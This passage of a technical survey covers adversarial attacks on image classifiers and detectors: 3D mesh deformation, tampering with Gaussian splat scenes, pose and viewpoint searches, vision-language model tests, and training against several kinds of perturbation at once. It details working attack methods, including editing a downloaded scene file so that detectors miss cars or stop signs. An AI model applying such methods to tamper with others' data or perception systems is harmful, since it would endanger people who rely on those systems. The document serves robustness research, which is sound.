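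The penalty resembles the one in stAdv, which Xiao also helped to develop, but it squares each difference, so MeshAdv favours gentle bulges over sharp creases. Suppose the displacement falls from 0.01 to 0 along a row of vertices. The penalty is 0.01² = 0.0001 if it falls in a single step, but 5 × 0.002² = 0.00002, a fifth as much, if it falls in five equal steps. Without squaring, the penalty would be 0.01 in both cases.

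The objects came from seven classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa. All were a single plain colour, so the classifier had to rely on shape. For each class, Xiao and colleagues picked 72 combinations of camera position and lighting in which both networks, DenseNet and Inception v3, labelled the unaltered object correctly. They then tried to get every rendering misclassified as each of the other six classes, which makes 3,024 targeted attacks per network.

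Attacks that moved vertices succeeded 100% of the time on DenseNet and 99.8% of the time on Inception v3. For the hardest target classes, the rates were still 100% and 98.6%. The largest movements were in sharply curved areas close to the camera, such as edges, where a small displacement changes the surface normals most. The same method worked almost as reliably when it changed the colours of the faces instead.

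To test whether people still recognised the objects, participants saw each altered picture for two seconds and chose between the true class and the target class. Of 3,820 answers from 49 people, 99.29% were correct, which shows that the dents did not change what the object was. The dents may still have been easy to notice, since someone can easily tell a badly dented aeroplane from a bicycle.

All these attacks used one fixed camera position. In a separate test, the team optimised each shape for several camera positions around the object, then measured how often the classifier predicted the target class from 20 new positions in the same range.

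| Positions used in the attack | Between 45° and 60° | Between 35° and 70° | Between 15° and 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

More positions helped, but even with 15 the attack failed about half the time across a range of 60°.

### A renderer with unknown settings

MeshAdv used the Neural Mesh Renderer, which is fast but ignores shadows and light that bounces between surfaces. Xiao and colleagues therefore rendered the altered shapes again in Mitsuba, a slower program that simulates light more realistically. With the same camera and lighting, 59.8% of the shapes still fooled DenseNet and 60.9% fooled Inception v3, but the classifiers rarely chose the class the attack was aiming for. So about two-fifths of the attacks depended on details of the simpler renderer.

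The team then assumed that the attacker knows the object, its outline in the picture and the classifier, but not the camera position or the lighting. The attack has four steps:

1. **Find the camera.** Adjust the camera position in the simple renderer until the object's outline matches the one in the realistic picture.
2. **Find the light.** Adjust five lamps and an ambient light until the object's colours match as well as possible.
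3. **Alter the shape.** Run MeshAdv with these estimates, changing them slightly at random during the search so that the result doesn't depend on their exact values.
4. **Test it.** Put the altered object back into the realistic scene and classify the new picture.

In the one example with a classifier, the classifier labeled an airliner as a hammerhead shark, as intended. In another example, an altered model of a rabbit placed in a room made an object detector miss a nearby chair. These examples show that rough estimates can be good enough, but the team gave no success rate.

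### MeshAdv's objections to the earlier attacks

Xiao and colleagues argue that changing normals, as Zeng and colleagues did, may produce implausible shapes. Some combinations of normals can't belong to any surface. A walk around a small square on a real surface ends at the height where it began. If the normals imply a climb of 0.3 along one side, a drop of 0.1 along the opposite side and no change along the other two, the walk would end 0.2 higher. Zeng and colleagues limited the change in pixel colours but did nothing to prevent such contradictions, so their success rate of nearly 90% for normals doesn't mean that someone could build the objects. A mesh always describes some surface, although its faces can still pass through each other.

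Liu and colleagues' lighting changes are visible, but they were aiming for realism, not invisibility. In some of their pictures, some pixel values had changed by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. They judged these pictures more natural than ones with pixel noise of the same size, but they did so by eye and did not ask other people to rate them.

Xiao and colleagues also object that the target classes in Liu and colleagues' examples were too similar to the original classes. This is true of a T-shirt and a miniskirt but not of a turtle and a rifle. The stronger point is that MeshAdv tested every pair of its seven classes, whereas Liu and colleagues showed selected examples of targeted attacks. Some of MeshAdv's classes are also similar, such as chairs and sofas.

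Another objection is that the weaknesses might come from Liu and colleagues' custom renderer instead of the altered objects. This concern is reasonable, but the results in Mitsuba show that it also applies to MeshAdv.

### What stayed fixed

Most of these attacks computed the change for one known camera position, which an attacker in the street can't choose. The renderers for lighting and meshes modeled only matte surfaces and left out shadows and bounced light, so their gradients don't account for the small shadows that real dents would cast or the moving highlights on a shiny car.

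None of the teams manufactured an altered shape. If someone prints a one-unit-wide model at a width of 20 centimetres, Liu and colleagues' limit of 0.002 becomes 0.4 millimetres, and the printer would have to reproduce dents of that size accurately over the whole surface. The success rates therefore apply only to renderings and can't be used to predict how a printed object would do.

In *RenderBender*, Hull and colleagues found only two attacks on lighting among the 28 works they reviewed, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Zeng and colleagues. They attribute this to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene, and also call for tests on newer networks such as vision transformers. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) partly fills both gaps. Its attack represents light as a set of adjustable point lamps and fooled OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP based on a vision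 transformer. To keep the images natural, the attack changes the lighting through a model trained to reconstruct it, rather than editing pixels.

### Scenes made of Gaussians

Many newer 3D scenes don't use meshes. 3D Gaussian splatting, a method from 2023, represents a scene as a large number of soft-edged blobs, called Gaussians, each with a position, size, rotation, transparency and colour. A program adjusts the blobs by gradient descent until their renderings match photographs of a real scene. This requires a differentiable renderer, so an attacker can use the same gradients.

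A blob's colour can also depend on the direction from which the camera sees it. The scene file stores this with spherical harmonics, usually nine numbers per colour channel, or 27 per blob. In a simplified example, a blob's red value is 0.5 + 0.3z, where z is 1 for a camera directly above, 0 at the side and −1 directly below. The red value is then 0.8 from above, 0.5 from the side and 0.2 from below. This feature is meant to reproduce reflections, but an attacker can use it to give the same object a different appearance that is hidden from some directions.

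An attacker can alter the photographs used to build such a scene. In *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024) attacked a CLIP model this way. They took 41 photographs of each of eight objects, such as an apple and a motorcycle, and used an iterative version of FGSM to change only the pixels showing the object. They built the scenes from 35 of each object's photographs and kept the other six camera positions for testing.

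| Pictures | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.9% | 2.1% |
| Renderings from the 35 positions | 95.4% | 12.5% |
| Renderings from the six new positions | 91.2% | 35.4% |

Much of the effect remained after the reconstruction, but it was weaker from new viewing positions. The results also varied widely between objects. CLIP classified a fire hydrant correctly in 8.5% of renderings from the original positions and 83.3% from new ones. Each object had only six new positions, so a single picture changes the accuracy for those positions by about 17 percentage points.

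An attacker who has the finished scene file can change the Gaussian blobs directly. The DAGGER attack, introduced in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses projected gradient descent to change their colour coefficients. After 11 steps, the object detector Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. DAGGER needs full access to the detector, and the paper gives individual examples but no overall success rate.

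The same paper describes CLOAK, which makes an object look different from different directions. The team rendered a car from 210 positions, giving it a road texture in 80 views from above, a stop sign in 20 views from behind and its normal appearance in the other 110. They then built a Gaussian scene from these pictures. Another detector, YOLOv8, missed the car in 78 of the 80 views from above. It also missed the car in 30 of the 110 normal views, so the car was sometimes hard to detect even with its normal appearance.

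Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, showed that an attacker can do this with only a downloaded scene file, without the original photographs or any access to the detector. The attacker renders about 25 views from the chosen direction, has an image generator edit them, and retrains the scene to match the edited views from that direction and the original views from everywhere else. This takes about 36 minutes per scene. Across six detectors, disguising a car as grass succeeded in 65.4% of the views in which the detectors had found the original car, and disguising it as road succeeded in 50.7%. Making a stop sign show a clock succeeded 58.6% of the time.

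Limiting each blob to a single colour did not consistently weaken the attack from the chosen direction. Colours that vary with direction mainly help hide the disguise from other directions. Two defences recovered little of the lost detection. *DefenseSplat* (2026), which filters fine detail out of the pictures, recovered 6.1% on average, and DEGauss, which alters the scene in advance to disrupt later editing, recovered 2.5%. Hull and colleagues had to rebuild both defences from their published descriptions.

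These attacks fit the definition of an adversarial example only loosely. If a person looking at the edited stop sign would also see a clock, the detector is right about the picture. The attack changes how the object looks from some viewpoints, so anyone who checks the scene from another side won't see the change. It also works only in digital scenes, since a real car can't take on a road texture when a camera is above it. The danger is to people who train or test their systems on scenes that someone else has tampered with.

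Other recent work uses Gaussians for different purposes. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates a new adversarial object from a text description, averaging the attack over many camera positions. *R-PGA* (2026) uses Gaussian scenes with adjustable lighting to design camouflage for real objects. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacks the networks that build a Gaussian scene directly from a few photographs. Tiny changes to the photographs badly distort the resulting scene before any picture of it reaches a classifier.

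## Changing only the pose or the camera position

An attacker can turn an object, move it or photograph it from somewhere else without changing its shape, colours or lighting. Six numbers describe such a change. Three give the object's position (left or right, up or down, nearer or farther), and three are angles. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it sideways. Moving the camera around a stationary object gives nearly the same pictures, apart from the background and the direction of the light.

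### Turning an object in depth

Turning an object in 3D hides some surfaces and reveals others, whereas rotating a flat picture only rearranges what is already in it. From the side, a bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide shows its full length and a row of windows. After a quarter turn in yaw, it appears only 2.5 metres across, and the camera sees the windscreen instead of the side windows. If the bus then tips forwards by 90°, the camera sees its roof or underside. Only roll, seen from straight ahead, resembles rotating a flat image.

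### Random poses of 30 objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 best. Each belonged to a different ImageNet class that might turn up in traffic, such as a school bus, a park bench or a German shepherd. They rendered the objects on a plain background so the classifier couldn't use the surroundings as a clue. As a check, they took 36 ordinary views of each object, upright and at three distances. Inception v3 labelled 83.2% of these correctly, better than its score on ImageNet photographs.

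To change the pose, they moved each vertex v of the model to

R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + T

where the three R's are rotation matrices and T is the shift in position. They then chose poses at random, a million per object under each of three lighting conditions. For the median object, Inception v3 was right in 3.09% of poses, which is the source of the widely quoted figure that it misclassifies 97% of the pose space. The average over the 30 objects was higher, at 7.1%, because a few did much better than the rest. The umbrella scored 49.9% and the street sign 26.3%, but the school bus only 3.5% and the jeep 0.3%. Lighting made little difference.

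The 97% figure depends heavily on which poses are counted. All three angles could take any value, so most of the buses were lying on their sides, standing on end or upside down. Suppose we call a bus roughly upright if its pitch and roll are both within 30° of normal. Each angle has a 1 in 6 chance of being in that range, so the chance that both are is 1 in 36. This doubles to 1 in 18 because turning both by 180° also leaves the bus upright. A classifier that recognised every upright bus and no others would therefore fail on 94% of the pose space.

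Distance also matters, and Inception v3 did best with nearby objects. The depth range was 28 units long, while the ordinary views came from distances of 4 to 8 units, so in most poses the object was farther away and looked smaller than in any ordinary view. When the object was very close, parts of it could lie outside the picture, since only its centre had to stay in the frame.

Smaller changes could also cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 10° of yaw, 8° of pitch or 9° of roll. A sideways move of 2 pixels was also enough. However, the starting poses were random, so many may already have been close to ones the classifier got wrong.

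### Random search against gradients

The team also tried to produce specific wrong labels. An unaltered object can't be made to look like every class, so for each object they targeted the 50 wrong classes that had come up most often. All three searches started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps.

| Search | Reached the target | Confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| More random poses | 78% | 0.29 |
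| Gradient estimated from small changes in pose | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The second method needs two renderings for each number it adjusts. It describes each angle by its sine and cosine, so it adjusts nine numbers and needs 18 renderings per step, while random search needs one. Part of the second method's advantage may therefore come from the extra renderings. The differentiable renderer was an early one that only approximates the derivatives, and its gradients were very noisy. It also used slightly different lighting and camera settings, so its 32% isn't strictly comparable.

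Gradient search worked much better here than on the 2D image rotations of Engstrom and colleagues, where ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps. The starting point probably explains some of the difference. The loss has many peaks in both cases, but a search that starts from the best of 300 poses is likely to be near a high peak already.

### Transfer and retraining

AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 got wrong with at least 90% confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so its result is weak evidence that errors transfer between classifiers. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception v3, compared with 19% of the poses that Inception v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence.

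Alcorn and colleagues then retrained AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs plus 1,300 misclassified renderings of each of the 30 objects. To see whether the training generalized, they tested the network on seven new objects from the same classes, such as a different model of the same type of vehicle.

| Random poses of | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
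| Seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The network had mostly memorised the 30 models. It may also have used the background as a shortcut, because the renderings were assigned to 30 new classes and all had the same grey background, which no ordinary photograph has. The team suspected that many more 3D objects would help, but no suitable collection existed at the time.

### Can people recognise the objects?

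Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the misclassified pictures as recognisable but did not test this on people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and at random rotations, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

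| Viewer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People took two seconds on average when they had no time limit. With only a glimpse, they did about as badly as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. The classifiers all mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of the stretcher's thin legs, while people were more often confused by objects with an ambiguous outline, such as a jellyfish that could pass for a lampshade.

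The test was slightly unfair to the classifiers, because nearly half of the unusual poses were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong, and the false name offered as a choice was EfficientNet's wrong answer. On the remaining unusual poses, the best of the five classifiers scored 82% and people scored nearly 100%. People also got a hint from seeing the two names.

So most rotations leave an object recognisable to someone who has time to look. We can't assume this for the whole 2018 pose space, because Ollikka and colleagues varied rotation but not distance or cropping.

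### ViewFool: a region of bad viewpoints

A 3D model from a shop doesn't exactly match any real object. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural radiance field, or NeRF, on pictures of the object to be attacked. A NeRF is a small network that represents the scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs the colour and density at that point.

To render a pixel, a program follows the line of sight from the camera through that pixel and samples points along it. The pixel's colour is

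Σ Tᵢ · αᵢ · cᵢ

where cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is the share of light that the material there blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets past all the points in front of it. Suppose the first point blocks 30% of the light and has a red value of 0.9, and the second blocks everything and has a red value of 0.2. The pixel's red value is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Training adjusts the network until such renderings match the photographs, after which it can produce views that nobody photographed.

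An attacker could now look for the one viewpoint with the highest loss. ViewFool looks for a whole distribution p of viewpoints, choosing the p that maximises

the average of L(f(R(v)), y) + λ · H(p)

Here v is the list of six camera numbers, drawn at random from p, and R(v) is the rendered picture. H(p) is the entropy, the average of −log p(v), which increases as p spreads out. Without H(p), the search would not favor a wider p, because the average loss over several viewpoints can never exceed the highest loss among them.

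For example, suppose the search chooses only an angle. The loss is 5 within a range 1° wide, 4 within a range 60° wide and low everywhere else. The entropy of an even spread over w degrees is the natural logarithm of w, which is 0 for the narrow range and 4.09 for the wide one. With λ = 0.5, the narrow range scores 5 and the wide one scores 4 + 0.5 × 4.09 = 6.05. The search therefore selects the wide range, which suits someone holding a camera, because they can't reliably keep it within a 1° range.

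The wide range also guards against flaws in the NeRF. A single viewpoint may fool the classifier only because of a rendering artifact, which is unlikely to have the same effect across 60°. As a third reason, Dong and colleagues say the entropy term keeps the search from settling too early on a poor local maximum.

In practice, p is a bell curve for each of the six numbers, squeezed to fit within fixed limits, so the attack adjusts six centres and six widths. A NeRF is differentiable, but computing the gradient for a full 400-by-400-pixel picture would take more than 300 gigabytes of memory. ViewFool instead estimates the gradient from the classifier's losses at 50 random viewpoints per step, so it also works as a black-box attack. The attack took about 11 hours per object on one graphics card.

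### Convolutional networks and transformers

Dong and colleagues tested this on 100 3D models so they could compare each NeRF rendering with a picture of the original model from the same viewpoint. The camera could circle the object completely, move through 140° vertically and tilt the picture by up to 30° either way. The two classifiers labelled about 80% of ordinary views correctly. Each table cell gives the error rate on NeRF renderings, then on the original models.

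| Viewpoint at the centre of p | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the entropy term | 96%, 87% | 91%, 77% |
| Found with λ = 0.01 | 98%, 91% | 92%, 88% |

As intended, the entropy term helped most on the original models. It widened the typical spread in the camera's horizontal angle from 4.6° to 21.6°. The 11-point gain for the transformer is more convincing than the four-point gain for ResNet-50, which could be luck because each percentage point is a single object and the team ran the experiment once.

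Random viewpoints within the same limits fooled ResNet-50 54% of the time and the transformer 48%. Both rates are far below the 97% in the 2018 study, whose limits were much looser. When Dong and colleagues restricted the camera to movements that only rotate, shift or resize the flat picture, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 98% to 85%.

They also tested eight real objects. They photographed each one about 100 times with a phone, trained a NeRF on the photos, used ViewFool to find an adversarial viewpoint, and filmed the object from around that viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified seven of the objects, including a school bus, a shoe and a pineapple, in 81–100% of the frames. It classified the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame. An orange looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues had similarly found error rates of only 4–5% for footballs.

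The team built ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 pictures of the 100 objects, from the distributions computed against ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried scored 70–80% on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large transformer. Adversarial training against pixel changes didn't help.

### Training on bad viewpoints

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns the attack into a defence through adversarial training in which the inner search looks for a distribution of viewpoints instead of a pixel change. The search uses several bell curves because an object may be hard to recognise both from above and from behind, and a single curve would either cover only one of those regions or include the easy views in between. A companion method, *ViewRS*, certifies that the prediction stays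 the same within a certain distance of a viewpoint.

Running this search for every object is slow. Viewpoints that cause errors on one object often cause errors on others, so *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) shares the distributions between objects, which also helps the classifier to generalise. Both papers report better robustness for several kinds of classifier.

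*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applies a related idea to OpenCLIP models, retraining less than 5% of their parameters. ImageNet-V+ is a larger successor to ImageNet-V.

| OpenCLIP model | ImageNet, before and after | ImageNet-V+, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.5%, 67.8% | 37.1%, 59.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.6%, 69.7% | 44.2%, 61.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2%, 77.3% | 53.2%, 69.8% |

Gains of 17 to 22 points with no loss on ordinary photographs are much better than the 2018 retraining achieved. However, ImageNet-V+ is a fixed set of pictures, and an attacker who searched for new viewpoints against the retrained models would probably find viewpoints that cause more errors.

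Before collecting any training data, a developer may also want to know which conditions make a model fail. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a software library that tests vision models on photorealistic simulated scenes. The library brings many earlier robustness tests into one framework, so a developer can combine them to check, for instance, whether a model misses an overturned mug only in dim light.

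### Vision-language models

In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked vision-language models starting from a single photograph. Their program cuts out the main object, estimates its 3D shape with a reconstruction network, turns and moves it, and uses a diffusion model to blend it back into the scene. It searches over six numbers that set the pose, looking for poses that make a CLIP-style encoder match the picture poorly with the correct description. The accuracy of OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 fell by 65–80%, and GPT-4o's performance at image captioning and visual question answering fell by almost half. One photograph doesn't show the back of an object, so the program has to fill it in. To limit the resulting distortions, the search also penalises pictures that a separate network rates as unnatural.

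More recent measurements mostly concern other skills than naming an object:

- *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests whether models can judge how far a product has turned about its vertical axis, using photographs taken every 5°. GPT-5.4's scores on different parts of the test ranged from 34.6 to 97.9.
- *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asks models how far along a task is. Most did substantially worse when the pictures to compare came from different camera positions. Reasoning step by step helped strong models such as GPT-5 only modestly.
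- *AnyCamVLA* (2026) describes robot-control systems built on vision-language models, whose success rate fell from over 90% to below 30% in one benchmark when the camera moved.
- *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares image encoders on marking the parts of an object from new angles. DINOv3 did best and SigLIP2 much worse.

A model can name a chair correctly from every side and still misjudge how far it has turned, so none of these results show that current models misidentify objects in odd poses. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash was already close to human accuracy at identifying such objects, though the rotations were random rather than chosen to fool it. The robot results do show that a changed viewpoint can still cause serious failures in systems that act on camera images.

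### Are these just unfamiliar pictures?

People rarely photograph buses upside down, so a classifier may fail on such images for the same reason it fails on anything missing from its training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places the 2018 attack on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to new kinds of data. Alcorn and colleagues largely agree. They compared some misclassified poses with all the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class and found nothing similar.

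Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time and tested 38 networks on them. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than for nearly upright poses, and networks trained on very large image collections usually lost the least. On videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects, accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs. The most damaging poses are evidently rare in such videos.

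If unfamiliarity is the main cause, more varied training pictures should help, as they did for OpenCLIP. Such pictures are harder to produce for rotations in depth than for flat rotations, because a program can rotate any photograph but can't turn the object in it without information about the object's shape. The network that performed best in Abbas and Deny's tests had been trained on rotated photographs. It became very robust to rotations of the whole image but remained less robust when the object turned in depth.

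Random viewpoints, unlike small random pixel changes, often cause errors because they are unfamiliar to the classifier. The useful measure of a viewpoint search is therefore how far it raises the error rate above the rate for random viewpoints. For ResNet-50, the error rate was 54% with random viewpoints and 98% with those found by ViewFool, which suggests that ViewFool finds specific weaknesses as well as generally unfamiliar views.

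These errors can still cause harm. A self-driving car has to react to an overturned bus even if its developers had no pictures of one.

However, some views contain too little information to identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes uncommon views from accidental ones, which hide an object's structure, such as a painting seen from its edge. Abbas and Deny give the example of a hammerhead shark whose head is out of sight. A person would also mistake it for another kind of shark, so the image isn't adversarial if a classifier makes the same mistake. Pose attacks usually exclude such views only by limiting the angles and distances, and the right limits depend on the object. An orange is recognisable from any angle, while a painting becomes unrecognisable after much less rotation than a bus.

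## Combining the families and comparing them

Training a classifier against small pixel changes also helped considerably against smooth colour maps and somewhat against bending, but hardly at all against large hue shifts or unusual viewpoints. Attackers can also combine several kinds of change, for example by rotating a picture and then adding noise.

### Noise training and rotation

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search over rotations and shifts on networks trained against ℓ∞ noise. The table compares the accuracy of these networks with that of ordinary networks.

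| Data and training | No attack | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, noise training made the network far more vulnerable to shifts but had almost no effect on its vulnerability to rotations. On CIFAR-10, it made little difference to how well the combined attack worked.

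When Engstrom and colleagues added ℓ∞ noise to rotated and shifted images, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each change alone. For example, if noise alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and rotation alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50.

### A trade-off in a simple model

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once. Their data has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of numbers. The first number, x₀, usually equals y. Each of the other d numbers is ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, for a tiny η. Each of these d numbers is almost useless for predicting y on its own, but their sum predicts it well.

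Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. For class 1, the sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time. Two attackers can exploit different weaknesses:

- An ℓ∞ attacker lowers every number by 0.04. The average sum drops to −200, but x₀ hardly changes.
- An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes may add up to at most 2, lowers x₀ from 1 to −1. The same budget can move the sum by only 2.

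A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore withstands the ℓ∞ attack but fails under the ℓ1 attack, while one that relies on the sum does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier on this data is wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

They found nearly the same conflict between ℓ∞ noise and shifts. If the numbers form a grid, a shift of up to 3 pixels each way can move x₀ to any of 49 positions, and it is then hard to find among the weak features. A classifier can ignore those positions and use the rest of the grid, but then ℓ∞ noise defeats it.

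The proof covers only this artificial data. Photographs may contain features that survive both kinds of change, so the size of the trade-off in practice has to be measured in experiments.

### Training on several families

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to multiple attacks. For each training image, they ran every attack and then trained either on all the results or only on the one with the highest loss. The table gives results for the highest-loss version, which did slightly better. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. The last column comes from two networks, each trained against one of the attacks, and gives the lower of their accuracies against those attacks. This is the best score a single network could reach if there were no trade-off between resisting one attack and resisting the other.

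| Attacks and data | Trained on the first | Trained on the second | Trained on both | Without a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise; rotation and shift, MNIST | 0.2% | 0.0% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| ℓ∞ noise; rotation and shift, CIFAR-10 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise; ℓ1 noise, CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |

Training on both attacks came within 5 to 8 points of the ideal, so the conflict was much milder than in the artificial data. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that random restarts might lower these accuracies, but Tramèr and Boneh list 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

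Training against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise together went much worse on MNIST and reached only about 50% accuracy. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the network had learned to ignore any value below the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. An ℓ2 attacker could raise a black pixel to 0.8, but the gradient is zero until the value passes 0.3, so projected gradient descent has no gradient to follow. The attacks used in training therefore failed, and the network appeared more robust than it was. The same mechanism probably explains why Square Attack did so much better than gradient attacks on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ noise.

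Running every attack on every training image also takes more computation with each added family. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes stochastic adversarial training, which instead picks one type of attack at random each time.

### Two changes to the same image

An attacker who wants to apply two changes to one image has to search for both. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) stacks the changes like the layers of a network. The attack uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for every layer's parameters, and updates all the parameters at each step. The order of the layers made little difference.

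They trained CIFAR-10 networks against noise of up to 8/255, flow fields that move pixels by up to 1.6 pixels, or both. These are the accuracies:

| Training | No attack | Noise | Flow field | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 81.3% | 38.1% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| Flow field | 83.6% | 0.4% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Both | 82.1% | 36.7% | 24.3% | 9.7% |

Training on noise gave networks some protection against flow fields, so Jordan and colleagues' conclusion that networks resist only the kinds of attack they were trained on is slightly too strong. Training on flow fields gave almost no protection against noise.

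Joint gradient steps work better for flow fields than for rotations, where the gradient is a poor guide. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) therefore first find the rotation and shift with the highest loss, then add noise to that version of the image. This sequential search can miss the combination with the highest loss. Suppose rotation A has a loss of 2.0 alone and 2.5 with noise, while rotation B has 1.8 alone and 3.5 with noise. The search picks A. Tramèr and Boneh avoid this by running a noise attack on each of several random rotations and keeping the worst result, which takes more computation.

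The attacker has to share one budget between the changes, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. Sharing the budget between two kinds of noise gains nothing against a linear classifier. If the full ℓ∞ budget lowers the correct class's score by 4 and the full ℓ1 budget lowers it by 6, half of each lowers it by 5, which is less than ℓ1 noise achieves alone. Results on real networks were similar, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Sharing the budget between noise and rotation reduced accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

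Rowe and colleagues object that sharing limits the attacker for no good reason, because faint noise is just as hard to see on a rotated picture as on an upright one. They allowed the full budget for both. Their CIFAR-10 results are as follows:

| Training | No attack | Rotation and shift | Noise | Worse of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9% | 18.5% | 53.0% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
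| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two | 84.7% | 77.4% | 50.7% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both together | 82.8% | 68.0% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Random choice of noise, rotation or both | 83.7% | 76.0% | 49.5% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

The network trained on the worse of the two attacks looked robust until the attacker used both, which cut its accuracy from 49.9% to 14.3%. Training on a mix of all three kinds of example worked best, even against the combined attack. On MNIST, the results of mixed training and training on combined examples were closer, and which did better depended on how heavily the training weighted robustness.

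### Scores across many attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks include three kinds of ℓp noise, colour maps, flow fields and elastic distortions, but none changes a 3D scene. Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, which makes accuracy alone hard to compare, so the benchmark divides a classifier's accuracy by that of a small network trained specifically against the attack and multiplies by 100. A classifier with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the specialised network reaches 60%.

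The highest average score was 67.76, from a classifier trained on three kinds of ℓp noise with extra data. A classifier trained only on ℓ2 noise, with a million synthetic images added, scored 65.44. The highest worst-case score was only 3.30. If the specialised network had 60% accuracy against the attack that produced this score, the classifier would have about 2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The worst-case score is a demanding measure because it depends on a single result out of 180. Flow fields and elastic distortions were generally the hardest to resist. In one set of experiments, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic distortions.

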